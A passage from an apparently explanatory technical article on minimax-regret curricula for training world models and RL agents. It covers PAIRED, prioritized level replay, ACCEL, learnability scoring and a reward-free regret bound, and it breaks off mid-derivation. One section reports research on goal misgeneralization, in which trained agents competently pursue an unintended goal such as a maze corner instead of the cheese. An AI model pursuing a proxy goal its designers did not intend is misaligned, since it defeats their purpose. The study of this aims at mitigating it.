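# Minimax-regret curricula for training world models that are robust across environments

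## World models, families of environments and minimax regret

A world model is a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will follow from an agent's next action, given what the agent has observed and done so far. World models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent gathers some experience, the network learns to predict that experience, and the agent then practises inside the network. It can do so without acting in the real environment, but the practice is only as good as the network's predictions. If the network gets the physics wrong, the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) will learn a way of walking that suits the wrong physics.

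The data a world model learns from matters a great deal, particularly if the agent will later work in many different environments. A curriculum is a procedure that chooses training environments during learning. Minimax-regret curricula for world models aim to produce a model whose policies come close to the best possible performance in every environment, including rare and awkward ones. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) built what they believe to be the first such curriculum that works before the agent's task is specified.

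### The two parts of a world model

One test case is the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses hilly ground. At each step the robot receives only a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which omits information such as how fast the legs are moving and what lies beyond the frame. The first part of the world model, an encoder $q$, therefore compresses the whole history of images and actions into a latent state $z$, a compact internal description of the situation. The encoder is recurrent, which means that it keeps a running summary and updates it with each new image. Ideally $z$ is Markovian, meaning that it contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future.

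The second part is the latent dynamics, $\hat{T}(z' \mid z, a)$, which gives a probability distribution over the next latent state $z'$ given the current latent state $z$ and an action $a$. The hat marks it as a learned approximation to the true dynamics $T$.

To train a policy, the program encodes a stretch of recorded experience into a latent state. From there the policy picks an action, the latent dynamics supply a next latent state, the policy picks again, and so on for a fixed number of steps. This is an imagined rollout. Rigter and colleagues draw 16 recorded sequences of 50 steps each and start a 15-step rollout from every one of the 800 latent states, which comes to 12,000 imagined steps per policy update. They make one update for every eight steps the robot takes in the real environment. ("Real" here means a conventional physics simulator, as opposed to the learned one.)

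The setup so far does not include a task. In reinforcement learning, a reward function $R$ defines the task by assigning a number to each state and action, but in many applications nobody knows $R$ when data collection starts. Reward-free exploration is the practice of collecting data without $R$, using an exploration policy whose only purpose is to gather useful experience. Once a task is specified, Rigter and colleagues label the recorded data with its rewards, train a reward predictor on them, and train a task policy in imagination against the predicted rewards, all without collecting new data. They use one Walker model for five tasks: walking, running, standing, flipping and walking backwards. Because the task is unknown during exploration, the exploration policy cannot skip the parts of the world that the task will not involve.

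### One model for a whole family of environments

Perlin noise, a standard method for generating terrain, produces the Walker's ground from two settings. The amplitude, between 0 and 1, controls how high the hills are, and the length scale, between 0.2 and 2, controls how far apart they are. A high amplitude with a short length scale gives steep, jagged ground. Each pair of settings is one value of the environment parameters, $\theta$, and specifies one environment in the family.

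The formal object is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced. In the reward-free version it is a tuple

$$\mathcal{U} = \{S, A, O, T_\Theta, I, \Theta\}.$$

$S$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of states, actions and observations, $I$ determines what the agent observes in each state, and $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameter values. The parameters act through the transition function $T_\Theta(s, a, \theta)$, so a robot that takes the same step on different ground ends up in a different place. "Partially observable" means that the images do not show the full state, and "underspecified" means that $\theta$ is not yet fixed. Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every time step, for instance as extra forces on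 a robot's joints, while Rigter and colleagues fix them for a whole episode.

A single recurrent world model can cover every terrain, because $\theta$ can usually be inferred from the history. After a few images and footfalls, the encoder has evidence about how steep the ground is. Histories from one terrain then land in one region of the latent space, $Z_\theta$, and the same latent dynamics make the predictions in every region. Sharing the model also lets what the network learns on one slope carry over to slightly steeper ones, and allows one task policy, defined over the whole latent space, to work on all terrains.

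The remaining choice is $\theta$ for each episode of data collection. The usual baseline is domain randomisation, which draws $\theta$ from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one. It is simple and has had successes, but it ignores how much data each environment needs. Rigter and colleagues class as most complex the terrains with an amplitude of at least 0.8 and a length scale of at most 0.4. A uniform draw produces such terrain with probability $0.2 \times 0.2/1.8$, or about one episode in 45. Flat ground may need little data because the strides there are so similar. On steep ground the model must also predict slips and falls, but domain randomisation collects no extra data for them. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because the network minimises its average error over the collected data, and mistakes in 2% of the episodes barely change that average.

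What counts as "uniform" also depends on the designer's choice of parameters. Suppose the designer had described the same terrains by the inverse of the length scale, hills per unit of distance, which runs from 0.5 to 5. A uniform draw over that range would put 56% of episodes at length scales of 0.4 or below, compared with 11% under the original draw.

Other families have the opposite imbalance. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired random instructions with random grid worlds, and most of the pairs were impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a world without doors. An agent trained on uniform samples of these pairs solved almost none of the test problems.

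### Regret and minimax regret

To do better than uniform sampling, one first has to say what "doing well everywhere" means. Fix a reward function for the moment. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$ is its expected return,

$$V(\pi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The regret of $\pi$ in $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable value there and the value $\pi$ gets:

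$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta).$$

The minimax-regret policy makes the largest of these gaps as small as possible:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \, \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \, \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta).$$

The inner maximum compares $\pi$ with a specialist, a policy that may be ideal for that one $\theta$ and useless elsewhere.

The minimax-regret rule predates reinforcement learning. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) for choices in which the decision maker cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) sets out the procedure as a table. The decision maker lists each option's payoff in each state, replaces each payoff with its shortfall from the best payoff in that state, and chooses the option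 whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Here is the procedure for two policies and three environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 100 | 60 | 10 | | | |
| Return of policy A | 90 | 30 | 10 | 43.3 | 10 | |
| Return of policy B | 80 | 45 | 5 | 43.3 | 5 | |
| Regret of policy A | 10 | 30 | 0 | | | 30 |
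| Regret of policy B | 20 | 15 | 5 | | | 20 |

A and B have the same average return. Maximising the worst-case return selects A, whose lowest return is 10, compared with 5 for B. Minimax regret selects B, because its return is never more than 20 below the best possible, while A achieves only half of the best possible return in environment 2.

The worst-return rule goes wrong here because no policy can get more than 10 in environment 3, so the comparison depends almost entirely on that environment. Policy A could drop to a return of 11 in both of the other environments and still win. A large family will nearly always include some terrain so steep that every policy falls over, and that terrain then decides the comparison. The problem is worse when an algorithm uses this criterion to search for training environments. Dennis and colleagues found that an adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's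 return has an incentive to build mazes whose goal the agent cannot reach. Regret removes this incentive because the best return and the agent's return are both low where nobody can succeed, so the gap between them is close to zero.

Dennis and colleagues match each way of choosing training environments to a classical rule for making decisions without probabilities. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely, and the return-lowering adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule. They also prove a result in favour of Savage's rule, minimax regret. Suppose every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is wider than the spread within either class. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that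 does so. Such a policy has a regret smaller than the gap in every environment, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so the failing policy cannot minimise the maximum regret.

The other two rules lack this guarantee. In one counterexample, a policy succeeds in all five environments with a return of 75 in each, while each of five rivals returns 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each rival. Ranking by average return puts every rival above the steady policy, 80 to 75, even though each rival's largest regret is 100 and the steady policy's is 25. No reweighting of the environments gives the steady policy the highest average, because under any weights at least one rival averages 80 or more.

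Minimax regret has its own weaknesses. It is not cautious in the everyday sense. In Bonanno's example, it selects an action that can pay as little as \$1 over one that never pays less than \$4. Its choice also depends on the best achievable return in each environment. If that return rises from 100 to 120 in environment 1 and both policies stay the same, the largest regret of A is still 30 but that of B rises to 40, so the choice changes to A. This matters for a robot because nobody knows the best achievable return on a given hillside, and a bad guess can change which policy, or which training environment, ranks first.

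Another objection is that minimax rules can undervalue data. Sadler (2015) recounts in *Minimax and the value of information* that Savage turned against the worst-return rule because it can lead a decision maker to ignore even extensive information. If one environment is hopeless whatever the agent learns, no observation improves the worst case. Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw, which matters for a method that decides which data to collect. Regret does remove hopeless environments from the comparison, but an environment whose regret no amount of data could reduce would still hide progress in all the others.

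### Training the model, or training inside it

A curriculum can enter this process at two points, and papers describe both in much the same terms. Rigter and colleagues choose the real environments that supply data to the world model, so their curriculum changes the model. Other methods start from a finished model and choose what an agent practises inside it.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, take the second route. For each of seven video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels by algorithm, they recorded a million transitions from 200 levels, with a mix of expert, half-trained and random play. They trained a world model on the recordings, along with predictors for reward and for the end of an episode, and then froze all of it. Half of the time the agent starts an imagined episode from a random recorded state, with a random length. The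 other half, it returns to start states and lengths that scored well earlier, where a high score means that things went better than the agent's own value estimate had predicted. (The scheme is an adaptation of prioritized level replay, an existing curriculum method.)

In all seven games, the agent trained with the curriculum scored higher on levels outside the recordings than an otherwise similar agent that practised in the frozen model with random starts and lengths. The margin ranged from 16% in CoinRun (6.20 against 5.36) to 41% in Jumper (5.78 against 4.11). There were only three training runs per game, but the gaps are several times the spread between runs.

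But the curriculum cannot correct the world model. If the recordings contain nothing like a certain kind of level, choosing different start states will not add it. The score is also computed from imagined rewards, so a start state can rank highly because it is instructive or because the model wrongly predicts high rewards from it, and the agent will practise both kinds. A curriculum for the world model itself can send the robot to collect the missing data, but it has to choose where before there is a reward function, so it cannot compute returns or regret.

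## How curricula for policies estimate regret

Curricula for policies have a reward function to work with, but even so they cannot compute regret. An agent's own return in an environment is easy to measure: run the agent a few times and take the average. The best achievable return is another matter. To find it, one would have to train a specialist to perfection in every environment the curriculum considers. Each method therefore puts something cheaper in place of that number, and a lot depends on how good the substitute is. (This literature calls a single environment, with its parameters fixed, a level.)

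### A second agent as the yardstick

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, is the method that Dennis and colleagues built on minimax regret. It gets the missing number from a second agent. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use, the antagonist learns the same task alongside it, and a third network, the adversary, builds the levels. One round of training goes like this:

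1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle per step.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. If the task rewards speed, the antagonist gets a higher return in a short, simple maze than in a long one, so the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns that level, the adversary has to find a harder one, which produces a curriculum.

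The argument that this produces a minimax-regret policy comes from game theory. The antagonist and the adversary earn the same reward, so we can treat them as one player. The protagonist loses whatever that player wins, so the game is zero-sum. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the game is zero-sum, each player's equilibrium strategy maximizes its worst-case reward. The worst case for the protagonist is the combination of level and antagonist with the highest regret, so its equilibrium policy minimizes the maximum regret.

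The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, but agents that learn against one another may never reach one. It also requires the adversary and the antagonist to coordinate their responses to the protagonist. Suppose the adversary builds only empty rooms, and both agents cross them perfectly. The adversary gains nothing by building a hard maze, because the antagonist has never learned to solve mazes, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve them while every level is an empty room. Neither can improve alone, so this is an equilibrium, yet the protagonist may have very high regret in mazes. Without coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

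The PAIRED paper tested agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents reached the goal of a labyrinth in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-lowering adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. In a second maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

PAIRED did worse at car racing in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), where its adversary laid out the tracks and found ones that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler as training went on, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones. The performance gap between two agents is a good estimate of regret only if the better agent is close to optimal, and here the adversary could widen the gap without teaching the protagonist anything.

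### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses neither the level builder nor the second agent. It draws levels at random, scores each one, and replays high-scoring levels more often.

The score depends on the agent's value estimate $\hat{V}(s)$, a network that learns to predict the return the agent will collect from state $s$ onward. At every step the program computes the temporal-difference error,

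$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t),$$

which is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate. It then adds up the errors over the rest of the episode, with later ones counting for less:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k .$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall off. The level's score is the average magnitude of $A_t$ over the episode. The score is low in a level the agent has mastered, because the network's predictions are accurate. It is also low in a level far beyond the agent's abilities, because the agent fails every time and the network learns to predict failure. High scores should come from levels in between, where the outcome varies from one attempt to the next.

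At the start of each episode, the program decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. For a replay, it draws level $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i).$$

$P_S$ is proportional to $\mathrm{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}$, where $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is the level's rank by score and a lower temperature $\beta$ favours high-scoring levels more strongly. With three levels and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%, and with $\beta = 0.3$ they are 89%, 9% and 2%. $P_C$ is proportional to the number of episodes since the level's last visit. Staleness matters because an old score reflects an earlier version of the agent, which may have improved since. On Procgen, PLR improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games. Combined with the leading earlier method, it raised test returns by more than 76% over standard training.

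None of this came with a guarantee about regret until Jiang and colleagues supplied one in 2021. They describe training as a game with two teachers. With probability $p$ the first picks the level with the highest regret, and otherwise the second picks a level at random. At an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most $2(1-p)$ times the range of possible returns. Their analysis also revealed a fault in the procedure, because the guarantee weakens as more levels are picked at random. If half of the episodes are replays ($p = 1/2$), the bound equals the entire range and so guarantees nothing.

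In robust PLR, the agent still plays the random levels and the program still scores them, but the policy updates only on replayed levels. In effect, $p$ becomes 1 and the bound shrinks to zero. On replicas of 20 Formula One tracks, robust PLR outperformed the original PLR (p < 0.001, ten runs) with half as many updates. The guarantee still applies only at an equilibrium, which training may not reach, and it assumes that the first teacher maximises regret.

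Replay also depends on the random generator to produce useful levels. ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) extends robust PLR by making small edits to high-scoring levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes a version for four-legged robots. New levels are almost flat, and a buffer keeps the 4,000 levels with the highest scores. In about 80% of iterations, the robot trains on 256 levels from the buffer. The program then copies each level and shifts two of its eight terrain settings by up to a tenth of their range. In the next iteration without training, it scores the edited copies and adds those with high scores to the buffer. Repeated edits can turn almost flat ground into complex terrain that a random draw would seldom produce.

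### Value-based proxies, and where the reward enters

The original PLR score counts good and bad surprises alike, so it doesn't correspond to regret, which is about how much better the agent could do. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two regret proxies, now the usual choices. Positive value loss keeps only the good surprises:

$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0).$$

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the value estimate with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever obtained on that level:

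$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat{V}(s_t)\big).$$

The first is heavily biased because it uses the current policy, which may be far from optimal, to estimate the achievable return. The second removes some of that bias by using the agent's best recorded attempt.

Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and $\lambda = 1$. The agent succeeds with probability $p$, and its value estimate is exactly $p$ throughout. A successful attempt beats the estimate by $1-p$ and a failed one counts as zero, so PVL averages $p(1-p)$. MaxMC equals $1-p$ once the agent has solved the level at least once, which is exactly the regret if perfect play always reaches the goal. For a level the agent has never solved, both proxies are zero, whether or not the level has a solution.

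All of these quantities depend on the reward. PAIRED subtracts one return from another, and a return is a sum of rewards. In the PLR score and in PVL, the reward appears directly in $\delta_t$ and again through $\hat{V}$, which is learned from rewards. $R_{\max}$ is the highest recorded return. None of these formulas can therefore be used during reward-free exploration. Setting the reward to zero until a task is given would not help, because the value estimate would settle at zero and every level would get the same score. Güzel and colleagues can use temporal-difference errors inside a world model only because their recordings include rewards.

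### How well the proxies track regret

Value estimates are rarely exact in practice, which makes the proxies less accurate. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the proxies in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that uses laser range readings to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They took the best agent from a set of PLR runs with MaxMC scores. They gathered 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and ran the agent on all of them again.

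They compared each proxy with the success rate $p$ and with learnability, $p(1-p)$, which is the chance of a successful attempt times the room for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. A regret score should do roughly the opposite, because on solvable levels regret falls as success rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much scatter that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value estimate is at fault, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't easily predict whether it will reach the goal. The worked example above fits that explanation, because with exact values PVL would equal learnability.

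Averaged over training, the levels in the PLR buffers had a mean success rate of about 85% and a mean learnability of 0.01 to 0.02. A random sample of levels had a learnability of 0.01, so on this measure scoring and ranking levels was little or no better than choosing them at random. In the ACCEL buffers, the agents already solved 94% to 97% of attempts.

Rutherford and colleagues then built a method around learnability, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav, SFL runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$, trains on those for 50 updates, then repeats the search. The selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%. To evaluate the agents, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. The methods performed about the same on average over all levels,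 but SFL beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on the worst levels. The comparison is reasonably fair, since SFL used no more computing time than ACCEL and fewer tuning runs than ACCEL or PLR.

The only other method that matched SFL was an oracle called Perfect Regret. It works like SFL but scores levels by $1-p$, the failure rate, and draws candidates only from solvable levels, where the failure rate is close to the true regret. The oracle's success is evidence that regret is a sound objective and that the usual methods fall short because they estimate it poorly.

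The failure rate is easy to measure, but the oracle that uses it also needs a filter to remove unsolvable levels. Without the filter, a level with a walled-off goal has $p = 0$ and gets a score of 1, the highest possible, although its regret is zero. Training never lowers that score, so these levels accumulate at the top of the ranking and the agent spends its time on levels it cannot solve. Rutherford and colleagues found that the same score performs poorly without the filter.

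This is how the scores compare, for a goal worth 1 and exact value estimates:

| Level | True regret | Failure rate, 1 − p | MaxMC | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved in 10% of attempts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved in 50% of attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

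The agent's record is identical in the first two rows, so no score that depends only on $p$ can tell them apart. In a grid maze, a path search can show whether a level is solvable, but there is usually no such test for a robot on a steep hillside. Learnability scores both rows at zero, so it neglects a solvable level until the agent first solves it by chance. It doesn't estimate regret, and it needs a task with a clear definition of success. Rutherford and colleagues also restrict it to deterministic environments. If a coin toss decided the outcome of a level, its learnability would stay at 0.25 however much the agent trained.

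### Easy starts and struggling learners

PLR and ACCEL often beat uniform sampling, which is odd if the scores are this poor. One possible reason, unrelated to regret, is that ACCEL begins with easy levels and domain randomisation doesn't. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of choosing levels well with the effect of an easy start.

Gilewicz and colleagues separated these effects in October 2026. They trained five simulated four-legged robots under 14 curricula, with five runs per combination, for 350 runs in all. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width. An episode counts as a success if the robot covers a set distance without falling. Every curriculum had the same budget of simulation steps, 300 million for one robot and a billion for each of the others, except that PAIRED's second agent used additional steps. Two of the curricula were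 controls without scores or replay. One drew terrain uniformly and reduced its difficulty to a tenth, and the other reduced each terrain's difficulty by a random amount.

These are the success rates on two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. "Random" terrain is drawn uniformly at a quarter of full difficulty. "Held-out" terrain consists of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, none of which appeared in training.

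| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Same, easy terrain only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Same, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability scores | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
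| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| Success-driven terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, ACCEL's advantage comes entirely from its easy start. Domain randomisation on easy terrain outperforms ACCEL on both robots without selecting which terrains to train on. This is partly because uniform sampling is such a weak baseline here. At full difficulty, the best policy from any method succeeds on 19% of terrains with Go1 and at most 5% with Barkour, so uniform sampling trains mostly on terrain that no trained policy can cross.

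On held-out terrain, by contrast, ACCEL leads the easy-terrain control by 6.5 points on Go1 and 10 on Barkour. The lead shrinks to 2.6 and 4.1 points against the mixed-difficulty control, so some of it comes from training on a range of difficulties. Robust PLR is a cleaner test of selection because it draws its levels from the same uniform distribution as domain randomisation. On random terrain it gained 11 points on Go1 and 12.6 on Barkour (p = 0.002 and 0.003), but it made no significant difference on the other three robots. Choosing levels by score therefore helps on some robots, but by less than a comparison with plain domain randomisation would suggest.

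The most consistent method in the benchmark, the success-driven terrain curriculum, doesn't estimate regret. It adapts standard practice in legged robotics, giving each group of simulated robots a fixed terrain with eleven steps of difficulty. A group moves up a step when at least half of its attempts succeed, and down when it covers less than half of the commanded distance. Gilewicz and colleagues ranked the methods on four sets of terrain for each robot. This curriculum was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of the 20 comparisons, against 11 for ACCEL and none for domain randomisation on uniform terrain. The rankings may change with longer training, because success on Go1 and Barkour was still rising when the budget ran out.

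A curriculum can also fail because the agent has lost its ability to learn. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor et al., 2026) studied PLR over two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles in three sizes. With the largest puzzles, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. Over the same period, the agent's network weights grew, and its value estimates became worse at ranking situations by the return that followed. PVL is calculated from those estimates, so the curriculum deteriorates along with the agent.

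The study then changed the agent and kept the curriculum rules the same. It capped the size of the value network's weights and trained the network to predict probabilities over ranges of return instead of a single number. Performance improved under PLR, ACCEL and SFL at all three sizes. When PLR training on the small puzzles continued to five billion steps, the unmodified agent's returns declined while the modified agent's kept rising. Performance also improved under domain randomisation, which doesn't use scores, so better scoring can't be the whole explanation. The agents probably cause some of the failures that people attribute to curricula. The study covers one benchmark and one learning algorithm, and it does not claim that the growing weights caused the decline.

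### Rare levels and the wrong goal

Minimax regret may also help prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. The standard example is a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is elsewhere.

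Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse this case for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose 1% of the training levels have the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return, which is too little for any real training process to reliably eliminate. Their first theorem generalises this. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the tolerance of the training process, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as near-optimal. But the same mouse may have a regret close to 1 in those levels, however rare they are. Their second theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels in the family. The proof assumes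 that the policy can see which level it is in, so that zero regret is achievable everywhere. If it can't, the bound loosens by the amount of regret that no single policy can avoid.

Experiments in three grid worlds tested this by comparing domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL as the share of telling levels in training varied from 0.001% to 10%. All agents were tested only on telling levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, domain randomisation produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, while robust PLR and ACCEL produced agents that pursued the cheese at a share of only 1%. Telling levels made up a far larger share of their buffers than of the random draw, as the theory predicts.

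But a buffer can only amplify levels it receives, and each method also failed once the telling levels became rare enough. ACCEL could still succeed when the random draw contained none of them, if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

The quality of the regret estimate mattered just as much. Each method was tested with two estimators. The first, which is similar to MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has recorded on a level and subtracts its current average return. The second replaces the recorded maximum with the true one, which a graph algorithm computes for each maze. In the third grid world, the mouse collects keys and spends them on chests. Most training levels have many chests and few keys, so hoarding keys is a good habit. The levels that reveal whether the agent hoards keys needlessly have many keys and only three chests. High returns are hard to reach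 by luck in those levels, so the recorded maximum stays well below the true one and the estimated regret is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation, and worse than robust PLR, probably because its edits gave the biased scores more influence over which levels it trained on. With the true maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three grid worlds at every share above zero.

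## From regret to model error when no reward is given

Every regret proxy described so far needs a reward function, but reward-free exploration doesn't have one. Rigter and colleagues instead consider the worst reward function that anyone could supply later. They prove that the regret a flawed world model can cause under that reward is at most a constant times the model's prediction error. Prediction error doesn't depend on a reward, so a curriculum can use it from the start.

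### The problem and its two assumptions

Suppose the training of a world model $W$ has ended, and someone now supplies a reward function $R$ that pays between 0 and 1 per step. For the environment with parameters $\theta$, the world model and the reward together form a simulator, $\hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta^R$. The policy with the highest return in that simulator is

$$\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R} = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta^R).$$

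The robot then uses this policy in the real environment, $\mathcal{P}_\theta^R$, where its return may be much lower. The reward-free minimax regret problem is to find the world model that keeps the worst such shortfall as small as possible:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \max_{\theta, R} \mathrm{Regret}(\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R}, \mathcal{P}_\theta^R).$$

Ordinary minimax regret selects a policy for a known task. This version selects a world model and takes the maximum regret over tasks as well as environments. A Walker model that yields good walking policies on every hillside still has high maximum regret if it yields a poor flipping policy on one of them.

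The argument assumes perfect planning inside the model, meaning that the designer can find $\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R}$ for any $R$ and $\theta$. Rigter and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model supplies unlimited practice data, though they don't expect an exact optimum in practice. Some planners fall well short of the optimum. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies planners that search over imagined action sequences, and finds that a world model can guide them only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined trajectory. The study also ran the planner with the real simulator as a perfect predictor, to separate this limit from prediction error. The bound below excludes regret from poor planning.

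The argument also assumes that the encoder preserves enough information for exact latent dynamics $T$ to exist. Under $T$, every policy earns the same expected return in latent space as in the real environment, for every $R$ and $\theta$. The only possible source of error is then the learned dynamics $\hat{T}$.

This is a strong requirement, because a single $T$ has to work for every environment in the family. If two hillsides give the same first image, the encoder assigns them the same latent state, and no single $T$ can predict both firm footing on one and a slip on the other. Strictly, the assumption holds only once $\theta$ can be inferred from the history, which would be a serious problem if ice looked like rock until the robot stood on it.

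A bad encoder can also make prediction error meaningless. If it gave every image the same latent state, the next state would be trivial to predict and useless for control. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. When they trained one model without the term that keeps its latent states spread out, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success rate fell on every task. DreamerV2, the world model that Rigter and colleagues use, has some protection because it also learns to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state.

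### Deriving the bound

The derivation measures error by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model gives the Walker a 10% chance of falling and the true chance is 30%, the distance is 0.2.

The main tool is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It limits how far apart the values of one policy can be in two simulators that share a reward function but have different dynamics. Write $\hat{V}$ for the policy's value under the learned dynamics and $V$ for its value under the true ones. The first reward is the same in both, so the values can differ only through what follows. Averaged over the policy's first action,

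$$\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0) = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}\,\hat{V}(z') - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}\,V(z')\Big).$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}V(z')$ splits the right-hand side in two:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}\big[\hat{V}(z') - V(z')\big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}V(z') - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}V(z')\Big).$$

The term on the right is the effect of a single wrong prediction, since it averages one value function over two distributions of the next state. The term on the left is the original gap again, one step later, at a state that the model predicted. Splitting that term in the same way, over and over, gives

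$$\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}V(z') - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}V(z')\Big].$$

Here $d(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)$ is the distribution of states and actions along the policy's imagined rollouts, with later steps counting for less. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Rigter and colleagues limit the effect of one wrong prediction to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times its total variation error. The lemma follows:

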